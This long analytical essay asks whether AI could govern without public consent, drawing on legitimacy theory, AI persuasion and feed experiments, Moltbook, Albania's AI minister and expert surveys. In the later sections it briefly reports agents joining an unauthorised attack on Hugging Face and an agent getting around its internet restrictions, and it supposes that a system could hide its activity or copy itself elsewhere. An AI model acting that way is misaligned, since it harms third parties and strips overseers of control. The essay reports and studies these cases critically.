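Equality, Chloe's last choice, now wins. If she exaggerates and gives growth 7 instead of 4, growth, her second choice, wins with 17. A superintelligence might detect the exaggeration from her behaviour. It would still need a rule for comparing the strength of Anna's feelings with Chloe's, and adding the scores assumes that a 10 means the same for everyone.

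Such circles are not inevitable. If everyone's views lie along one line, such as from low to high taxes, and each person prefers options nearer their own, the middle voter's position beats every alternative. Circles become more likely when a decision involves several values at once, as governing a whole society always does.

These examples show that optimisation cannot replace politics entirely, because people have to settle the weights, the scale and the rule for combining preferences in some other way. But those people need not be the public. A dictator could set the growth weight to 0.7, and the system would maximise the total just as efficiently as it would for a parliament. People could also agree on an objective once and never have a chance to revise it. Power would therefore not rest on optimisation alone, but whoever held it might not need the public's continuing consent.

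### Legitimacy when the ruled cannot understand the ruler

Even if a system could govern without consent, people could still ask whether it had the right to. Legitimacy has also been a practical source of power. Hume counted belief in a ruler's right to govern among the reasons people obey. A ruler with obedient machines would need that belief much less.

Danaher separates two worries about rule by algorithm: hiddenness (the secret collection and use of people's data) and opacity (reasoning that people cannot follow). He thinks opacity threatens legitimacy at least as much as hiddenness, although it has received less attention. Keeping a human on the loop may not help, because an official who cannot understand a recommendation is badly placed to overrule it.

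Whether opacity matters depends on what makes a decision legitimate. Some philosophers look only at results, so they would consider an incomprehensible system that reduced crime and poverty more legitimate than a comprehensible one that did not. Others look at the procedure, including whether the people affected could understand it and take part. Danaher thinks both matter. He argues that if only results mattered, a court could justify treating witnesses cruelly to get more accurate evidence, and if only procedure mattered, a respectful process would be legitimate even when it clearly led to bad decisions.

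Danaher models his argument on one by the philosopher David Estlund about "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. If there are correct answers to political questions, and some people are better at finding them, then giving those people authority should make decisions more legitimate. Danaher extends this to algorithms, arguing that if they find better answers than people do, anyone who cares about results has a reason to let them decide, even if people can then no longer take part in their own government or understand it. He argues that resisting these systems would mean giving up real benefits, and that adopting them without losing human control and understanding would be hard.

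Estlund rejected rule by experts, calling the step from knowing best to having the right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know exactly what a patient should eat, but that does not entitle the doctor to force the patient to eat it. Similarly, a superintelligence's good answers would give people a strong reason to listen to it, but even the best answers would not by themselves entitle it to force people to comply.

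Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity makes rule illegitimate only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of obligations towards them. For example, if a benefits office refuses a claim and nobody can explain why, the claimant cannot appeal properly. The wrong is the loss of a proper appeal, which the office might avoid by giving everyone a fresh hearing before a human judge. Volkov adds that algorithms do not seem to have such obligations in the way human rulers do, so critics of algocracy need a different argument.

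This is a serious problem for anyone who objects to algocracy only because it is opaque. It is less serious in the cases governments face now, where a public office uses the algorithm. The officials who chose the system still owe claimants an explanation, even if they hand the decision to software. Volkov's difficulty would become pressing only if no identifiable person or institution were responsible for the system.

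Rost argues that theories of government assume "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of rulers and ruled. He applies six tests to a superintelligent ruler: legitimacy, accountability, whether people can correct it or shut it down, freedom from domination, limits on its scope, and resilience. He finds that it fails four of them for structural reasons. Better institutions might fix the problems with scope and resilience, but he thinks the other two need new political theory.

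One requirement is that governments justify their power with reasons citizens can understand. A superintelligence might have excellent reasons that no citizen could follow. It could offer a simplified version, but citizens could not tell whether that version was honest.

The other failure concerns domination, in the philosopher Philip Pettit's sense. A person is dominated if someone else has an unchecked ability to interfere in their life, even if they never use it. A slave with a kind master is therefore still unfree. By this standard, even a perfectly benevolent superintelligence would dominate the people it ruled unless they could effectively challenge its decisions, which would be hard because it would be far more capable than they are.

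Rost's standard is demanding because failing any one of his six tests rules out a proposal, and he acknowledges that existing institutions do not fully pass them all. People may also be able to judge a ruler without meeting the requirement to understand its reasons. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. To judge that, people need to check its record, much as patients can compare surgeons' survival rates without knowing how to operate. This works best for a limited task with results anyone can check, and much less well for a ruler whose decisions take decades to show their effects.

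Consent also requires a record that the ruler does not control. Most legislators know less about monetary policy than the central bank does, but they can look at prices, question its governor and change its mandate. Rost warns that such checks could fail together, because they all depend on people being able to judge what the ruler is doing. If the same AI system set interest rates, compiled the inflation figures, drafted the governor's answers and advised legislators on whether to change the law, the legislators would have no independent way to tell whether the system was doing its job.

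## Experiments on AI persuasion and on ranked feeds

If Shah is right that power will come from optimisation, the ability to change minds should matter less as AI improves. That would be a large change, because democratic governments depend on persuasion to gain and keep authority, as Argyle notes in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*. Experiments can show how well AI persuades people, and whether a system that only chooses what people see can steer them without making an argument, but they cannot show where power would come from in a future society.

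### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

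The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The best performers in each expert group won up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in opinion, in points, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
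| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, using the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI | Instructions to argue with facts | about 13 |
| AI held to human speed and length | The same | about 9.7 |

Among people who had opposed the proposal they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. The coaching let debaters see what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

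The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' pace and length. It normally replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. In Bostrom's terms, its advantage was in speed rather than quality. This gives some support to a reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, who argued that AI should take longer to surpass people at persuasion than at mathematics, because evolution has shaped people far more for persuasion. In practice, though, people who use AI to win arguments have no reason to slow it down.

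The contest also suited the AI because it took place entirely in text, between strangers, and the human persuaders could not paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply. A trusted friend, a good salesperson or a politician speaking face to face might do better than the debaters.

Most of the effect also wore off. In September 2026, the researchers asked the participants again, usually about ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. One conversation therefore has little lasting effect, but it is unknown whether the effects of regular conversations would add up.

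### How developers can optimise persuasion

An earlier and much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), examined what makes a model persuasive by having 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message.

Giving the models personal information about each listener added less than half a point to their effect on average, though many people worry about AI tailoring its arguments this way. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. The instructions mattered more. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while asking it to appeal to moral values made it less persuasive than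 telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

The researchers also optimised persuasion directly. They trained a second model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely downloadable model from about 6 points to 9. That made it as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o that had probably taken about 50 times as much computing power to train. The method added much less to the leading companies' own models.

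This procedure undermines Shah's contrast between persuasion and optimisation. The system maximised the change in someone's opinion, so better optimisation made persuasion more effective. The people who chose this objective also chose which opinion to promote.

Fact-checking software, which the researchers compared with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when the researchers told it to concentrate on facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. This version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower.

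False claims do not seem to cause the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The models that persuaded best made the most claims, and a model that produces dozens of claims in a few minutes may run out of well-supported ones. In the later experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether people felt their partner had made things up.

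Votes are probably harder to change than opinions on single policies. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on voters before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant talked to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. The conversations changed people's preferences more than television-style video advertisements usually do, even though participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. According to Nature Asia (2025), arguments about policy worked better than arguments about personality, and in all three countries the models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

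### From opinions to actions

Changing people's opinions gives a ruler or a company little power if their behaviour stays the same. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

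The researchers found no correlation between a method's effect on opinions and its effect on signing petitions, although they compared only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. In the second experiment, giving information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies at raising support for a petition but the worst at getting signatures. It raised the signing rate by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a combination of all the methods. The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Much of its influence on behaviour therefore came from getting sympathisers to do something they had not got round to doing.

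In the fourth experiment of the debaters study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by 21 pence, more than three times as much. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and detected no remaining effect from either.

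An unexpected pound is a very small stake, and a signature takes little effort. The researchers also paid people to take part, which solved a real campaign's hardest problem, getting people to listen. If 2% of voters agree to a long conversation with an AI that moves each of them by 13 points, the average voter moves by 0.26 points. A method that moves people by only 5 points but reaches 20% of voters moves the average by 1 point.

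### Feeds that change what people see

Social media companies do not have this problem, because people open their feeds without being asked. A feed algorithm chooses and orders posts, usually to keep users engaged, and can influence them without making any argument.

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta switched randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithm to a chronological feed. These users engaged less with the platforms and saw different political content, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Showing people fewer posts from like-minded sources also had no detectable effect on polarisation. Many readers took these results as evidence that feed algorithms have little political influence.

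Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, give a reason to doubt that conclusion. In 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching the algorithm off changed almost nothing, as in the Meta study. But switching it on for people who had been using the chronological feed did have effects:

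- They were 5.2 percentage points less likely to cut back on their use of X.
- They were 4.7 points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime.
- They were 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.
- They were 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

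Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side. In PsyPost's article *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, one of the researchers said that the changes in opinion were small by the usual statistical standards but appeared after only seven weeks, while most people have used such feeds for years.

The algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists and far fewer from news organisations. Some users began to follow the activists, whose posts would then also appear in a chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off may have had so little effect because it had already changed whom people followed. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. The results come from one platform in one year, and its owner can change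 the algorithm at any time.

Gauthier and colleagues tested the feed that X had built. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the feed themselves, using a browser extension that 1,256 American users of X ran for ten days in the summer of 2024. The extension left feeds unchanged for the first three days. A language model then identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour, and the extension moved them down for some people and added more of them for others.

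People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a 100-degree scale, than those whose feeds had not changed. People who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. These differences are small, but each is about as large as the change in American partisan feeling over three years. Anger and sadness also changed while people were using the feed, but not in the survey afterwards. The reordering had no significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes, and 74% of participants noticed no difference. X could therefore probably rank posts to make its users a little less hostile to one another without losing many of them.

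### Argument compared with ranking

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, compared the two kinds of influence directly. They asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a large catalogue, and secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used a search engine that put sponsored books near the top, while others talked to a chatbot:

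| How the system promoted sponsored books | Share of people who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search engine, higher placement | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, placement first in the list | 26.8% |
| Chatbot, active persuasion | 61.2% |
| Chatbot, persuasion with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot, persuasion that it tried to conceal | 40.7% |

Choosing at random would give 20%, so placement in the search engine had no clear effect, while persuasion by the chatbot tripled the rate. People who chose under persuasion were about as willing as the others to keep their book when the researchers offered them $1 instead.

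Ranking has the advantage when a company can repeat it every day for hundreds of millions of people. It can also change behaviour without changing beliefs. In the Meta study, the algorithm kept people on the platforms for longer, but their politics stayed the same. Shah's claim needs this kind of influence, which involves neither argument nor agreement. But governing people takes much more than keeping them scrolling, and no feed experiment shows a platform getting people to pay a tax or obey a law they reject.

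When a feed did change political opinions, persuasion was probably still involved. X's algorithm exposed people to activists who argued against the investigations into Trump. Ranking gave the company power over which persuaders people heard, so it worked together with persuasion.

### Whether people would adapt

People meeting a persuasive AI for the first time may be easier to influence than people who have dealt with one for years. Consumers learned to ignore banner advertisements, and email providers built filters against spam. If society develops similar resistance to AI persuasion, experiments may overstate how much AI will influence people.

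Individuals have so far shown little sign of such resistance. In the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues found that warnings and labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. When they later revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping their book fell by only about five percentage points. But a warning a few minutes beforehand is not equivalent to years of experience, so this is weak evidence about long-term adaptation.

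Institutions could adapt too. Platforms might require users to prove they are human, which would limit whom an AI could reach. Rivals could also use AI. In the experiments, the AI argued for one side and nobody replied, but voters in a real campaign would hear from both sides, and the effects might largely cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that both sides using AI could give power to the companies that supply the models, since they can decide which positions their AI will argue for.

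*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* replies that an AI would not have to persuade everyone. It could concentrate on the people who are easiest to influence, or on those with the most power, such as the heads of AI companies. As evidence, the essay cites people who have damaged their lives after becoming absorbed in conversations with chatbots. These cases suggest that long relationships with AI can have effects that a 14-minute conversation would not reveal, but they do not show that an AI could target a cautious executive and produce the same result.

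A better reply is that adaptation offers little protection against good advice. People learn to ignore advertisers because advertisers often mislead them, but they have no reason to ignore an adviser that is usually right about their taxes, health and careers. An AI that gave such advice could gain great influence without deceiving anyone. It could look for actions that benefit both the user and its owner, then truthfully tell the user how they would benefit. As a leader in the US Senate in the 1950s, Lyndon Johnson gained power partly by finding out what other senators wanted and arranging exchanges that suited them, and an AI could do the same for millions of people at once.

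Each user might be right to accept the advice and still prefer that the owner did not become so powerful, but a single user who refused it would lose its benefits and barely affect the owner. Competition between AI advisers would help if users could tell which advice was best and switch easily. It would help less if the most popular adviser learned more from its users and so improved faster than the others.

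In this scenario, persuasion remains a source of power, and people consent to each piece of advice but never to the combined effect. None of the experiments tests this. To test it, researchers would have to give many people an excellent adviser for years and measure how much they came to defer to it. Even then, they would learn only how individuals respond when the rest of society works as before, not what happens when nearly everyone relies on the same few systems.

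## Cases of machines coordinating people and public business

Experiments on persuasion and feeds test individuals, but governing also involves institutions, money and people who can refuse to cooperate. A few real cases include some of these. One can judge who holds power in each case by asking who set the objective, who could refuse, who could switch the system off, and whether anyone still had to be persuaded. Such cases can show that a mechanism exists, such as software setting workers' pay without negotiating with them. None involves superintelligence, so they cannot show how a far more capable system would fare against people who wanted to stop it.

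### Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, works like the discussion site Reddit, but only AI agents are supposed to post. Within days, the agents appeared to have founded a religion about crustaceans, written manifestos against humanity and begun to invent a private language. Shah sees the site as a sign that machines are learning to govern. He writes that humans "may observe but cannot intervene", while the agents debate, revise their positions, form coalitions and generate norms.

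People could easily intervene on Moltbook. Li (2026) recounts in *The Moltbook Illusion* that the security company Wiz found the site's database unprotected, and that it showed about 17,000 human accounts running the 1.5 million agents, or 88 each on average. The news site 404 Media found that people could also post directly as any agent.

Li tried to measure how much the agents did by themselves. Their software wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read the site and decide whether to post. A person can interrupt this schedule by telling an agent to post at once. Li measured how irregularly each agent posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. An agent that posts after gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.18. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores 1.3. Li classed scores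 below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced.

Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear. Li also traced six viral phenomena, and none had started with a clearly autonomous agent.

Timing is indirect evidence, since an agent might post irregularly because its computer kept crashing. Li also searched the posts for signs of human prompting, such as promotional language, but found no significant association between these and timing. Li concludes that the two measures capture different kinds of human influence. That may be true, but without an association, the wording of the posts does not confirm the classification based on timing.

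A security breach that took the site offline for 44 hours provided a better test, because owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that irregular agents had more attentive owners, though not that the owners wrote the posts. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but people were almost certainly heavily involved.

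Even an agent that kept to its schedule was following a person's instructions. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners write the files that set what an agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it discusses, although some owners probably leave it a lot of freedom. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that strict limits in agents' instructions changed their behaviour overnight, but softer guidance had little effect.

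The agents also did little of the debating that Shah describes. *Form Without Function* found that they hardly ever argued and that their votes carried little information. In Li's data, 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and agents returned one another's comments far less often than people do on social networks. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), based on the first three and a half days, found a network structure like that of human communities, but notes that many other kinds of network have it too.

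On Moltbook, owners set the agents' objectives and could withdraw them, and the site's operators could restrain individual accounts or shut everything down. Four accounts had produced about 32% of all comments, and their share fell to 0.5% after the operators intervened. Nobody had to persuade the agents to accept a decision, but no decision required anyone to pay a tax or give up a house, so Moltbook is a poor test of whether machines could govern without consent.

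Shah also writes that the system "does not degrade in the absence of human contribution". But three-quarters of the agents that Li had classed as autonomous disappeared from the later data, perhaps because their owners never reconnected them. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which covers the site up to 6 October 2026, found that activity grew explosively for a few weeks and then slowly declined.

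### Albania's AI minister

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced in September 2025 that an AI system called Diella would become minister for public procurement, the government's buying of goods and services. It would assess every bid independently and make public tenders "100% free of corruption", according to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). Diella had begun that January as a chatbot on the government's website. Kosovo 2.0's *Diella* (2025) explains that a presidential decree had authorised Rama to create a virtual ministry.

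No public evidence shows that Diella decided any contracts in its first year. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the head of the Public Procurement Agency said the project was "still in development" and its technical specifications had only just been drafted. Diella has no staff or budget of its own, and the government never named anyone legally responsible for its decisions. The opposition has taken the question of responsibility to the Constitutional Court.

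By November 2026, the government was describing a more modest role for Diella. Diella introduced a new system of centralised procurement in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. *Rama on the new procurement model* explains that AI would analyse risks and prepare documents, and that Diella would keep a virtual file on each business so that firms no longer had to collect paperwork for every bid. These clerical tasks would be useful, but they are much less than choosing the winners. An undated notice from the government's Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, also treats AI in procurement as a future goal, to be reached by the autumn of the following year.

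Rama also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, to work on a range of procurement processes. *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that, contrary to the original idea, the process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen", and that anyone with concerns could check it manually. He expected losing bidders to want to inspect every page before believing that the winners deserved to win. So although the government had promised to take people out of the decision, it still expected to have to persuade bidders that the decision was fair.

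People also control the software. Albania's National Agency for the Information Society built Diella and runs it, using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. Prosecutors had not indicted them by August 2026. Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, and ABC Color reports no sign that anyone had misused the system. The investigation still shows the weakness in Rama's original promise, because the officials who choose the program's criteria and control its data can take bribes even though the program cannot.

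Diella has progressed slowly, but a working version might still be dangerous. Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* that liberal democracies depend on officials who argue with their superiors, delay orders and sometimes disobey. Automation could remove these officials and leave "no one to persuade". He thinks keeping a person in the loop would not be enough, because isolated workers clicking "approve" would have only formal control.

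Livermore considers procurement one of the more defensible uses, since Albania has a recognised corruption problem and matching bids to requirements looks like a technical task. But he warns that even procurement can be political, because a governing coalition could lock in neutral-looking criteria that stop local officials from using contracts to build alliances against it.

This supports part of Shah's conclusion, since citizens who can now plead with a clerk might eventually have nobody to plead with. However, people could still pressure whoever was able to rewrite the algorithm, and a government that controlled it would still have to win elections or suppress them.

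### Drivers and couriers

Unlike Diella, ride-hailing and delivery apps already assign jobs to large numbers of people, set the pay for each job and can suspend workers' accounts. The companies choose the apps' objective. A driver can refuse a job or log off, but the app offers the job to someone else and the driver loses the money.

Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, studied 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in Britain. After Uber introduced a pricing algorithm in 2023 that varied passengers' fares and drivers' pay separately, its median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%. Drivers' average hourly income, adjusted for inflation but before costs, fell from more than £22 to just over £19. Uber disputed the findings. The drivers volunteered their data, so they may not be typical, and comparing pay before and after the change cannot rule out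 other causes, such as more drivers competing for the same passengers. The figures are consistent with a system that can reduce pay without first getting drivers to agree to a new rate.

In 2019, drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, pushed back by switching off their apps together for a few minutes. The software detected a shortage and raised the price, and the drivers logged back in to take the better-paid trips. If one driver out of 200 logs off, supply falls by only 0.5%, which may not affect the price, but if 150 do, it falls by 75%. The drivers had no say in the algorithm's objective, but they could change the data it used once they had persuaded one another to take part.

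Couriers for the American company DoorDash tried something similar in a campaign called #DeclineNow, urging one another to reject orders that paid less than $7. Such campaigns are fragile because each courier who joins leaves more orders for the others, which gives them a reason to abandon the campaign and take the work.

Courts and governments have more power than the workers do. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for several drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court considered their involvement little more than symbolic. A European Union directive now requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account, and gives member states until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law.

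New York City's minimum pay formula for ride-hailing drivers, which accounts for the time they spend waiting without a passenger, shows both the strength and the limits of such rules. In 2024, Bloomberg reported that Uber and Lyft were locking drivers out of their apps during quiet periods, which reduced the recorded waiting time. The companies looked for the cheapest way to comply, and drivers lost working hours as a result, although the city could change the formula again.

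The companies' algorithms could manage drivers from day to day, but the companies still needed to persuade voters to protect their business model. In 2020, a California law threatened to make them treat drivers as employees, with a minimum wage and other benefits. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and others spent about $200 million on a campaign for Proposition 22, a ballot measure that exempted them, and about 59% of voters approved it.

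### Agents acting without approval

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is the closest of these cases to what Shah describes. People had given the agents a task, but the agents coordinated on actions that nobody had authorised, and Hugging Face had no opportunity to refuse.

OpenAI then stopped the agents, which it could do without their agreement because it controlled their computers. But it acted only after the attack, and the ability to switch a system off is of limited use if nobody notices the problem in time. A more capable system might hide its activity better or copy itself to computers that its developer did not control. This case does not show whether people could stop a system that did this.

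### Political limits on AI

AI companies need land, electricity and permission to sell their products, and outsiders can withhold all three. Some American data-centre projects have already been cancelled because of local opposition. A pause on grid approvals in Texas is another obstacle. Texas also passed a law in 2025 that lets the grid operator cut power to large new data centres in an emergency.

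A local refusal may not stop a project. In 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a plan for a large data centre, but the developer kept pursuing it outside the city limits. Cancellations may do more to delay companies as a whole and raise their costs than to set a fixed limit on their computing power. Such delays could still affect self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues point out that political and regulatory constraints could substantially slow AI's deployment even if it met the technical conditions for self-sustaining acceleration.

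OpenAI also paused training twice in August and September 2026, the second time after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. It then shelved a release planned for October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. These decisions show that people at the company could still halt a very valuable system. They are weaker evidence of democratic control, because OpenAI's managers made the decisions and can reverse them, and a pause at one company does not bind its competitors.

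The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. A very profitable company might be willing to pay this, so the power to take a model off the European market may be the stronger threat. However, the EU cannot stop a company from training the same model elsewhere or using it internally.

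The White House accord of September 2026 is a counter-example to the claim that optimisation replaces persuasion, because it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. If a company that signed it decided that an outside audit was slowing it down too much, the government could not use the accord to make it comply. The government would have to persuade the company to continue or Congress to pass a law.

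## What experts and the public say in surveys

In 2026, AI Impacts, a research group, and the Forecasting Research Institute each published results from a large survey of experts. Neither survey has a headline question about superintelligence. AI Impacts asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the Forecasting Research Institute asks about a demanding version of AGI. The answers are only indirect evidence about the technical claims. Public polls are more direct evidence of whether people would accept being governed by AI.

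### AI Impacts' survey of researchers

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis included 1,580 people.

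Their combined forecast gives a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, a threshold called "high-level machine intelligence". The date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 one. This threshold is stricter than Bostrom's because it includes physical work, but looser because it doesn't require machines to outperform people by any particular margin.

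Zvi's *AI Impacts Survey* quotes the instructions from the 2023 round, which told researchers to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption". A researcher could therefore answer 2042 and still believe that no country will ever put a machine on a jury. The forecast is about what machines could do, so it doesn't support the political claim.

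When AI Impacts asked instead when every *occupation* could be automated, the 50% date was 2098, 56 years later. The gap is odd because a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large, though the different wordings probably contribute. Most news reports give only the earlier date. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, an analyst at AI Impacts favours combining the two sets of answers and showing how widely individuals differ.

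AI Impacts also asked about an intelligence explosion in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Of the 2,778 respondents, 299 judged an argument close to Good's. The argument is that if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Among those 299 respondents, 29% thought the argument likely to be broadly correct, and another 24% gave it roughly even odds. Researchers could accept the argument and still doubt that AI will do nearly all the research any time soon.

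The researchers' worries don't fit well with Shah's view that persuasion is becoming less important. In the 2024 survey, 77% of them considered large-scale manipulation of public opinion a substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. They may not expect such manipulation to happen, but they evidently think that changing people's minds will still be worth someone's effort.

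### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and superforecasters, along with members of the American public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May 2026. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

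Panellists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the year this would happen if it did. The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050, and the superforecasters' were 80% and 2047.

Because the 2050 date depends on that assumption, combining the medians gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The experts' 75% date was 2065, which gives a 60% chance by then (0.8 × 0.75), so the overall chance reaches one half between 2050 and 2065.

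A system that only just met this definition would beat nine professionals in ten but might lose to the best, so it might not be superintelligent. However, a footnote to the same results describes AGI as beating *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That description is much closer to superintelligence, and panellists who had it in mind would probably have given later dates.

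Panellists also forecast how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale of historic technologies. On average, experts gave an 11% chance to the top level, which puts AI on a par with the rise of humans. They gave the highest chance to AI being a technology of the century, like electricity.

One forecast from this round was nearly met before the survey closed. When the survey opened, the longest software tasks that any AI completed with 80% reliability, on METR's measure, took people 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the deadline, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so more than four-fifths of the expected increase had already happened.

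Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. If the proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, announced in November 2026 holds, the event came 14 years before the deadline. That would not make the 60% forecast wrong, but some experts' forecasts were much further from the outcome. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts gave a probability of only 30%, while another quarter gave 81%.

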